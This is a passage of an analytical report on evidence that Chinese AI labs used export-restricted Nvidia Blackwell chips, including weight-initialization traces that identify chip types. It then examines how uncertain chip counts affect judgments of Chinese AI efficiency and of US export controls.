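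Other evidence makes it unlikely that DeepSeek did the main training on Ascends. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the initial training of large models. There are exceptions, such as Zhipu (Z.ai), which says it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips. DeepSeek could be another, but its work with Huawei does not show that it is.

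### Moonshot AI and China Telecom

The next accusation concerned Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A GB300 system combines Blackwell chips with Nvidia's central processors. Kratsios thought Moonshot had probably used the chips for training.

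Kratsios did not specify whether the servers Moonshot acquired are the ones in Thailand. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) treats them as the same. If so, the servers are outside China and none of them count toward its holdings. According to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Kratsios made the accusation under his own name and cited American intelligence. It therefore deserves more weight than the anonymous remarks about DeepSeek. But he published neither the evidence nor the number of chips, and Moonshot did not comment.

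In October 2026, B300s were found on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, through monitoring pages that were open to the internet. The discovery, which The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes, is good evidence that the chips were in mainland China, because the monitoring software identified the model and the internet addresses were Chinese. An address can mislead if traffic passes through a relay, though that would be an odd way to run a monitoring page. The discovery does not identify the chips' owner, since telecom operators also host other companies' machines. It also can't support an estimate of the total, because it covers only machines whose monitoring pages were left exposed.

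CNBC then reported that Moonshot had tried to rent Blackwells in European data centers. According to Infobae, one of CNBC's four anonymous sources described arrangements for groups of 8,000 or more chips. Two sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve users, while another said it was also interested in training. None reported a completed deal, so estimates of China's chips should not include these 8,000. A cluster that size far exceeds the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, so the supplier would now probably need a license.

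Later that month Bloomberg reported on contracts in companies' filings with Beijing regulators. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* repeats Bloomberg's report that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s. At eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, or 640 H100e. Moonshot disputes the report, but a filed contract with a number of servers, a date and a price is stronger evidence than an anonymous account. No other quantity in the Blackwell claims rests on such a document.

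The price suggests that the servers are in mainland China. The contracts value each one at 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million), roughly four and a half times the American market price. One of CNBC's sources said the proposal for chips in Europe was for Moonshot to pay 30 to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer. A company that could rent abroad on those terms would have little reason to pay four and a half times the market price for servers outside China. But the comparison is rough, because the contract value may include financing or several years of operation.

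These servers cannot have trained Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, but they may have helped to run it. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot quickly ran out of computing capacity for K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list.

### How model weights can identify a chip

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, argued that six Chinese models contain numbers whose arrangement reveals the type of chip that generated them. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had published the models' weights, so anyone could download and examine them.

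Before training begins, software sets a model's weights to random-looking numbers, a step called initialization. A generator called Philox calculates these numbers from a starting number, or seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, a widely used framework for developing AI models, divides this work among many threads, which run in parallel on the chip. Each thread fills one position in the list of weights, then skips ahead by the total number of threads to fill its next one.

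The total number of threads therefore determines where each number lands. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 threads puts its numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that carry out the calculations. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 2,048 threads per SM for large sets of weights on both Hopper and Blackwell chips.

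| Chips | SMs | Total threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of a model's starting weights, but some stay the same. A model has a row of weights for each symbol it can read, and the row for a symbol that never occurs in the training text may not change. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for those that reproduced the unchanged weights, then tested the best matches on weights left out of the search.

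With trillions of attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by chance. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The six models scored between 49 and 1,385. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, and MiniMax-M3 matched the layout of a B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the layout of a GB200 or GB300.

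### Testing the method

DePue also generated the starting numbers on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash exactly. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the last 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian-language article. An H100 could not reproduce the V4-Flash rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, so the chip's layout accounts for the difference. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows.

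The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The method cannot distinguish an H100 from an H800 or H200, because they have the same number of SMs. The V3 result therefore fits DeepSeek's account of training on H800s but does not rule out H100s.

DePue found one alternative explanation, AMD's MI300X chip, which normally uses 304 computing units but reproduces the Blackwell layouts when only 148 or 152 are active. DePue could test this for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips produce slightly different results in some calculations. Of the 377 surviving values for which the two differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The other five models can't be tested this way, but AMD is an unlikely explanation for them because a developer would have had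 to switch off half of each chip in exactly the right way across the machines that initialized the model. The Vanguard notes that the AMD hardware is also restricted from export to China, so this explanation would still imply access to banned chips.

Outside checks are still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình*, a Vietnamese article, reports that, according to DePue, unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results. Soha also cites an analysis from 14 November that found the public code repository had data for five sets of weights but not for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard found no comment from the companies.

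The evidence for V4-Flash is nevertheless strong. Hundreds of rows match bit for bit on one chip and not on another, which is very hard to explain by chance, and anyone with a B300 could expose a false result. The next strongest evidence is for Kimi K3, because DePue tested it on a real GB200, although AMD remains a remote possibility. The evidence for the other models relies more on the statistical search.

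### What a trace can prove

A trace shows which type of chip generated the starting weights, but not whether the same type did the training, which takes weeks and needs far more computing power. DePue's report acknowledges that the trace "supports, without proving," that Blackwells also trained the models. Yet its central claim, quoted by Claburn in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, is that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models".

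The inference is reasonable because initialization normally happens at the start of a training run, and a developer with only a few Blackwells would have no obvious reason to initialize a model on them and then move it to Hoppers. But developers carry weights from one generation of hardware to another. According to Financial Express, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code contains mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches a B200 or B300. Kimi K3.1-Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and would have inherited K3's trace whatever chips Moonshot used for the later training. The six models therefore represent at most five separate initial training runs.

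The trace also doesn't show who owned the chips or where they were, since a GB300 leaves the same pattern in Thailand as in Inner Mongolia. Kimi K3's trace is consistent with Kratsios's allegation about GB300s, but a GB200 would have left the same trace. V4-Flash's trace fits The Information's account of eight-chip servers, a common configuration for B200s and B300s. V4-Pro's trace matches a GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72 linked chips. These racks would be harder to dismantle and smuggle than eight-chip servers, so DeepSeek may have rented chips abroad for V4-Pro even if it used smuggled ones for V4-Flash.

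The absence of a Blackwell trace is also weak evidence that a company doesn't use Blackwells. Soha reports that the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had Hopper traces, but those companies could use Blackwells for inference or for unreleased models. DePue recovered no trace at all from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In February the unnamed official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips, but ordinary training or different software could also explain the missing trace.

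### From training runs to numbers of chips

DePue's estimates of the number of chips do not come from the traces. They start from each model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which determine roughly how many calculations training required:

number of chips = calculations required ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilization × training time)

DePue assumed that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash entirely on Blackwells running at 35% of their peak speed. Finishing in six to eight weeks would take 1,000 to 1,500 chips. Doubling the training time would halve that number, and the actual training time can't be determined from the model's weights. DePue's full range for this one model is 250 to 4,500 chips.

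The Russian-language article gives estimates of 3,000 chips for V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3, and about 12,000 for all five runs. If the relative uncertainty for V4-Flash applied to the whole group, the total could be from about 2,400 to 43,000. According to The Vanguard, DePue's group is not confident in its chip counts. The group's cost estimates of $200 million to $300 million each for some of the clusters are not independent evidence, because they are the assumed number of chips multiplied by about $70,000.

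Converted at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the reported quantities are small beside Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025.

| Claim | Blackwells | H100e | Compared with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, lower reported figure | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.8% |
| Moonshot's August contracts | 256 | 640 | 0.1% |
| DePue's five training runs | 12,000 | 30,000 | 4.5% |

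Two thousand Blackwells would still be a large addition for a single company such as DeepSeek, nearly doubling the 5,400 H100e of older chips it has disclosed.

Adding these figures to a national total would count any smuggled Blackwells at DeepSeek or Moonshot twice, because Epoch AI and CNAS already cover them in their estimates of how many chips smugglers bring in. The rows may also overlap, because DeepSeek may have trained V4 on the smuggled chips that The Information described.

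The claims also cannot show whether the smuggling estimates are too high or too low. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, so the 12,000 in DePue's estimate would be less than a tenth of those. Rented chips could also account for all 12,000. Financial Express cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for ByteDance alone, three times what DePue's five runs would need. Fernholz attributes to Epoch AI a figure of about two million chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, more than four times Epoch AI's published median.

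The evidence that Chinese labs have access to Blackwells is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many. For a count of China's chips, this access matters mostly because it affects the assumed mix of chips. The B300s on China Telecom's network and in Moonshot's contracts support including Blackwells among smuggled chips, but they do not establish what share of those chips are Blackwells.

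## What the uncertainty allows one to infer about scarce computing power

Chinese AI labs have worked with fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals for several years, which looks like a natural experiment in how much computing power matters. If the Chinese labs fell far behind, chips must be decisive, and if they kept up, either chips must matter less or the labs must use them unusually well. Both conclusions depend on how large the disadvantage was, so an error in the chip counts changes the answer.

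### A national example

Each tenfold increase in computing power tends to improve models by a similar amount, so researchers use a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold difference counts as 1:

effect of a tenfold difference = capability gap ÷ log₁₀(ratio of computing power)

Epoch AI measures the capability gap with an index that combines many tests. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the whole world has 20 million H100e of computing power. From that figure, the table subtracts the low, middle and high values of ChinaTalk's April 2026 total for China, which includes rented chips.

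| China | Rest of the world | Ratio | Log₁₀ of the ratio | Lag per tenfold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 18.2 million | 10.1 | 1.00 | 7 months |
| 2.8 million | 17.2 million | 6.1 | 0.79 | 9 months |
| 4.8 million | 15.2 million | 3.2 | 0.50 | 14 months |

The ratio varies threefold, but the estimated effect of computing power varies only twofold because it depends on the ratio's logarithm. If China's total is larger, its disadvantage is smaller, so the same seven-month lag implies that computing power matters more. The calculation also attributes the whole lag to computing power, although differences in data, staff or methods could account for some of it.

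How far Chinese AI lags behind American AI is about as uncertain as the number of chips China holds. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that his company was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American labs, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A month earlier, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* reported a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, citing Stanford University's AI Index.

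Two models can have similar percentage scores on a test despite a large difference in the computing power used to train them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how a model with a much smaller training budget can catch up on a test with a maximum score. The leading model approaches the maximum first and has little left to gain, so the gap in scores shrinks even if the gap in computing power does not.

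### Evidence from individual models

Researchers can also estimate the effect of computing power without counting chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's parameter count and amount of training text to calculate the computing power used to train it, then compared that with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They also accounted for release date and developer.

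Researchers found that a tenfold increase in computing power raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A model that scores 75% would therefore improve to about 87%. The researchers attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the computing power used to train them.

Their result shows how uncertainty about China's total computing power affects judgments of Chinese skill. Suppose an American model scores 85%, and each country's best lab trains with computing power in proportion to the country's total. A Chinese model should score about 72% with a tenth of the American model's computing power, and about 79% with a third. A Chinese model that scored 79% would therefore be as efficient as the American one if China has 4.8 million H100e, but about three times as efficient if it has 1.8 million.

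The 0.79 figure averages over very different models. Among the major developers, the effect was 1.10 for the half of models trained with less computing power and 0.47 for the other half. The estimate for the larger models is better for comparing leading labs, and it implies that a given shortage of chips would have a smaller effect. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of its figures for closed models are outside estimates, although the main result holds without them.

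Comparing one Chinese model with one American model reveals little. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single developer, models near the top of the range used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. A difference that large can easily hide a threefold to tenfold national disadvantage.

Errors also grow when researchers convert a capability gap into a claim about efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how fast AI developers improve their methods by asking how much less computing power they need each year for the same result. The answer depends on k, the assumed benefit of additional computing power. With k at 0.20, efficiency improved about fourfold a year, and with k at 0.12, about twentyfold. The relationship is roughly:

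yearly efficiency gain = e^(yearly improvement not due to computing power ÷ k)

Halving k squares the efficiency gain, so a fourfold gain becomes sixteenfold. The same applies to the claim that Chinese labs make up for missing chips with better methods. If the chip counts leave the value of computing power uncertain by a factor of two, the labs' efficiency can be much more uncertain.

### DeepSeek's cluster and DeepSeek's fleet

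When assessing a single company, one must also decide which chips to count. If an American lab with 100,000 H100s had produced a model as good as DeepSeek's V3, DeepSeek's apparent efficiency would depend on which of its chips one compared with the American lab's.

| DeepSeek's computing power | H100e | Apparent efficiency compared with the American lab |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster that trained V3 | 2,048 | 49 times |
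| All chips DeepSeek has disclosed | 5,400 | 19 times |
| SemiAnalysis's estimate of the fleet | 27,700 | 3.6 times |

The ratio of 49 is meaningless because it compares one cluster with a whole company. Comparing training runs gives smaller ratios. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many chip-hours as V3, though it was trained on H100s. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's total training used a tenth as much computing power as that of OpenAI's comparable o1, but calls the o1 figure speculative.

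The training run shows how many chips someone would need to repeat DeepSeek's published method. To estimate what a lab needs to invent such a method, the fleet is more useful, because, as Epoch AI points out, AI labs spend most of their computing power on experiments. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours equal 6% of what 5,400 H100e can provide in a year, or 1% of what 27,700 can. The fleet is still an imperfect measure, because DeepSeek shares it with High-Flyer.

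Liang's remarks to investors show that the date of a chip count matters too. According to Yicai Global, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in May 2026, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek released V4 in April, so it must have developed the model largely with fewer than 10,000 chips. Dividing V4's performance by the May total would make DeepSeek look less than half as efficient as it was.

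Liang's figure is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek already had access to Hoppers worth 24,500 H100e in January 2025. Either that estimate was too high, or Liang left out chips that DeepSeek rents, shares or would rather not mention. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that his figure comes from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. The transcript also mentions 16,000 Huawei chips allocated to DeepSeek, which Liang considered equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. At 2.5 H100e per B-series chip, the Huawei chips would be worth 10,000 H100e, so Huawei may account for much of the recent increase.

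Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, but given their standard error, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8. DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency comes mainly from a few well-documented training runs, not from a reliable measurement of the whole company.

### Why the errors do not cancel out

Random errors in labs' chip counts would be fairly harmless. Some labs would seem to have too many chips and others too few, which blurs the relationship between chips and results and makes the effect look smaller than it is:

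estimated effect = true effect × variance of true computing power ÷ (variance of true computing power + variance of the errors)

Both variances are on the logarithmic scale. If labs' true computing power typically differs from the average by a factor of about three, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the estimated effect is about a quarter too small. If the estimates are also off by a factor of three, the estimated effect is half its true size. A researcher who knows how large the errors are can correct for this bias.

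If every Chinese lab has three times as many chips as researchers think, comparisons among these labs stay correct because the ratios between them do not change. Compared with American labs, however, the Chinese labs look three times as efficient as they are. A study like that of Mertens and colleagues estimates each developer's efficiency separately. In such a study, a developer that always disclosed a third of its computing power would appear three times as efficient as it is, but the estimate of how much computing power helps could still be correct. Hidden chips therefore distort claims about Chinese efficiency more than claims about how much computing power helps.

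There is good reason to expect such one-sided errors. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs benefit from understating their computing power, because it makes them look efficient and less in need of restricted chips. But a lab that wants to recruit researchers has reason to boast about its chips, as DeepSeek did in job advertisements.

Uneven scrutiny can create the opposite error. Journalists and officials have investigated DeepSeek's chips far more than those of less successful labs. Two labs might each own 20,000 chips and disclose 10,000. If one releases a famous model and investigators then find its other 10,000, it will appear to have twice as many chips as the other lab. Computing power will then seem to explain its success, even though both labs had the same amount.

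Hidden supply also tends to grow when the rules tighten. From February to April 2025, Nvidia sold China about 400,000 H20s, or roughly 60,000 H100e, before Washington blocked the chip. In the three months after the restriction, smugglers brought in an estimated 44,000 H100e, based on the Financial Times' figure of $1 billion in smuggled chips. A researcher who looked only at legal sales would see a quarterly loss of 60,000 H100e. If all the smuggling was a response to the new rule, the real loss was 16,000. Some smuggling would have happened anyway, so the real loss was probably between the two figures. If Chinese models then kept improving, the researcher might wrongly conclude that a large cut in supply had made little difference. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once Washington lifted the H20 restriction, which supports the view that smuggling responds to the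 rules.

Many Chinese companies also turned to rented chips in data centers abroad after the rules tightened in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Those chips help train Chinese models, but counts of chips entering China don't include them.

Even a perfect national count would not show how much computing power each lab can use. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 about 3,000 times. But dozens of developers share the chips, much of the capacity goes to inference, and large groups of Ascends have historically run well below their peak speed. Blablová and Rahman therefore doubted that the chips would be enough to produce leading models.

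Some of the computing power behind a Chinese model may also be American. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefits from computing power that someone else paid for. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs severalfold. Ignoring this makes a lab's own chips look more productive than they are, and makes scarcity look less harmful than it would be without access to stronger models.

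### What DeepSeek's success says about the export controls

Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek's success that the export controls had failed and that advanced AI does not require huge numbers of the best chips. Allen told Congress that the first conclusion had some merit but rejected the second.

Grunewald and Fist give two reasons for rejecting the view that the controls had failed. They argue that effective restrictions had not been in force long enough to make much difference, because DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s bought before October 2023. They also argue that better chips would have made the models even more capable.

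The timing argument is strong for V3 and R1 regardless of the size of DeepSeek's fleet, because DeepSeek could have bought all its H800s legally whether it had 2,224 or 10,000. The argument is much weaker for V4, which DeepSeek released two and a half years after the ban on the H800. The evidence that someone initialized V4 on Blackwells suggests that DeepSeek got around the controls instead. In that case, one can infer something about enforcement from V4's performance, but little about how well a lab can do without advanced chips.

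The argument about better chips is probably right, but the improvement would have been small. Grunewald and Fist put the H800's handicap at 10 to 30%, so replacing each H800 with an H100 would have been like having 1.1 to 1.4 times the computing power. The estimate from Mertens and colleagues implies that this would raise a score of 75% by only one or two percentage points. A much larger number of chips would have helped more than slightly better ones.

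In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success had made export controls more important. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. His conclusion depends both on the chip counts and on how dangerous one thinks it would be for China to catch up.

A lab that is short of chips can still invent better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known improvements researchers could have developed under various limits on their hardware or total operations. It concluded that such limits, and therefore American export controls, would probably not slow the discovery of new methods dramatically. Only quite severe limits, at a tenth to a hundredth of what the leading models of 2025 used, might do so. Errors in the chip counts affect this finding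 fairly little, since the study found that even doubling a limit has a relatively small effect. However, a lab can discover an efficient method on a few chips and still lack enough of them to train its largest model.

### Whether China already has enough chips

Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough computing power to build the most advanced AI. He said that China makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream" chips and could connect more of them because it has plenty of energy.

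One can infer almost nothing about AI from the 60% figure. According to ChinaTalk, it probably refers to older kinds of chips, such as those in cars and washing machines. After correcting ChinaTalk's figure for the B200's speed, its comparison implies that a B200 is about 10,000 times as fast as a typical car chip.

Huang's argument is stronger if one considers only AI chips. China's total of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e is far more than the 2,048 chips that trained V3. If "enough" means enough to build a model no more than a year behind the best American ones, Chinese labs have already shown that they have enough. Companies that build applications on existing models also need little more. The founder of one such company told AFP that the restrictions had little effect on these companies because few of them train their own models, The Straits Times reported.

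But China may have enough computing power to follow closely without having enough to lead, and adding together weak chips hides the difference. ChinaTalk warns that when slow links connect many weak chips, updates to the model can arrive so late or out of step that training fails. According to Grunewald and Fist, the best banned chip in 2025 was about seven times as good for training as the best one that American companies could legally sell to China, so matching a cluster of 10,000 banned chips would have taken about 70,000 legal ones and far more links between them. By mid-2025, Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand Ascends, according to Blablová and Rahman. Nobody had shown that Huang's method worked at a much larger scale.

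Knowing China's total would not settle this dispute, wherever it fell in the range. Even 4.8 million H100e could be too little for the largest training runs if most of it came from scattered H20s and Ascends, while a few hundred thousand Blackwells in one place could be enough.

### What Chinese labs say

In 2024, Liang said DeepSeek's main constraint was the chip bans rather than a lack of money. In 2026, he told investors that computing power was the biggest constraint and that the gap with the United States was mainly one of resources rather than know-how, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

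His consistency makes the claim somewhat more credible because his circumstances had changed, with DeepSeek turning away outside investors in 2024 but raising money in 2026. Still, both statements suited him, since a shortage of chips is a flattering explanation for being behind. He also said he hoped to buy chips "at a reasonable price", which suggests that price is part of the problem.

Liang claimed that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the American labs' computing power, according to Yicai Global. A twentyfold difference is 1.3 orders of magnitude, so a lag of 12 to 18 months works out to 9 to 14 months for each tenfold difference. That is within the range of the national example, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Liang also estimated that training a model with 800 billion active parameters would take about 50,000 GB300s, OKDiario reports. At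 2.5 H100e each, those would equal 125,000 H100e, six times what DeepSeek had. If he is right, the shortage limits the size of DeepSeek's future models much more than it limited V3.

The most specific claims came after Washington restricted remote access in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A person familiar with its operations said that capacity in China could not make up the difference. If so, China's large total stock of chips is little help to Moonshot, whether because the chips are unsuitable or because other companies are using them. But this is an anonymous forecast of the worst case.

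Z.ai (Zhipu) has missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, but the new chip rule can't explain the whole delay. One source told Reuters that American companies' safeguards against distillation had also held up the model, and Moonshot faces the same obstacle. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to slow smaller updates soon and the chip rule to affect mainly the long training runs behind flagship models.

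The new rule may still provide better evidence than another national count. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do. If these two slow down more than their Chinese competitors after unlicensed suppliers have to stop serving them in February 2027, the difference would show how much the lost chips mattered, and researchers would only need to know which labs lost the most. The comparison would be imperfect because Z.ai apparently uses some overseas computing power too. The Business Times reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling its models, so the safeguards could also affect each of them differently.

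### Which conclusions survive

| Conclusion | Does it hold across the range of chip estimates? |
|---|---|
| China has much less computing power than the rest of the world | Yes, between a third and a tenth as much |
| More computing power produces better models | Yes, and studies of individual models support it without chip counts |
| DeepSeek trained V3 with relatively little computing power | Yes, whatever the size of its fleet |
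| A tenfold disadvantage costs a particular number of months | No, the result ranges from 7 to 14 months even with a fixed lag |
| DeepSeek is a particular number of times as efficient as its rivals | No, the result varies fivefold even if one compares only whole fleets |
| The controls reduced the number of foreign chips in China | Probably, but not by a known amount |
| China's disadvantage is growing or shrinking | No, the uncertainty is larger than any likely yearly change |

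Judging what the controls achieved requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without them. China accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data center sales while the A800 and H800 were legal. A fifth of the world's 20 million H100e would be 4 million. ChinaTalk's central estimates for legal and smuggled foreign chips add up to 0.9 million, and the upper ends of its ranges add up to 1.9 million. But booming American demand might have reduced China's share even without controls. If that share had fallen to a tenth, China would have bought 2 million H100e, and the upper estimate would imply that the controls barely reduced the number of foreign chips it obtained.

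The trend is even harder to establish. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in computing power between American and Chinese labs had not changed much, and expected it to widen as American companies built larger data centers. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The national totals cannot confirm either view. ChinaTalk's estimate for China roughly doubled between April and November 2026, but part of the increase came from a change of method rather than new chips, so comparing the two figures would overstate growth.

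This uncertainty also matters for policy. ChinaTalk reports that John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's. Even if every chip outside China were American, a Chinese total of 1.8 million H100e would be almost exactly at the cap, and 4.8 million would be three times the cap. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, instead limits exports to chips at most 10% better than the best that China can make in large numbers. Officials can check whether a chip meets that limit by testing it, without knowing how many chips China has.
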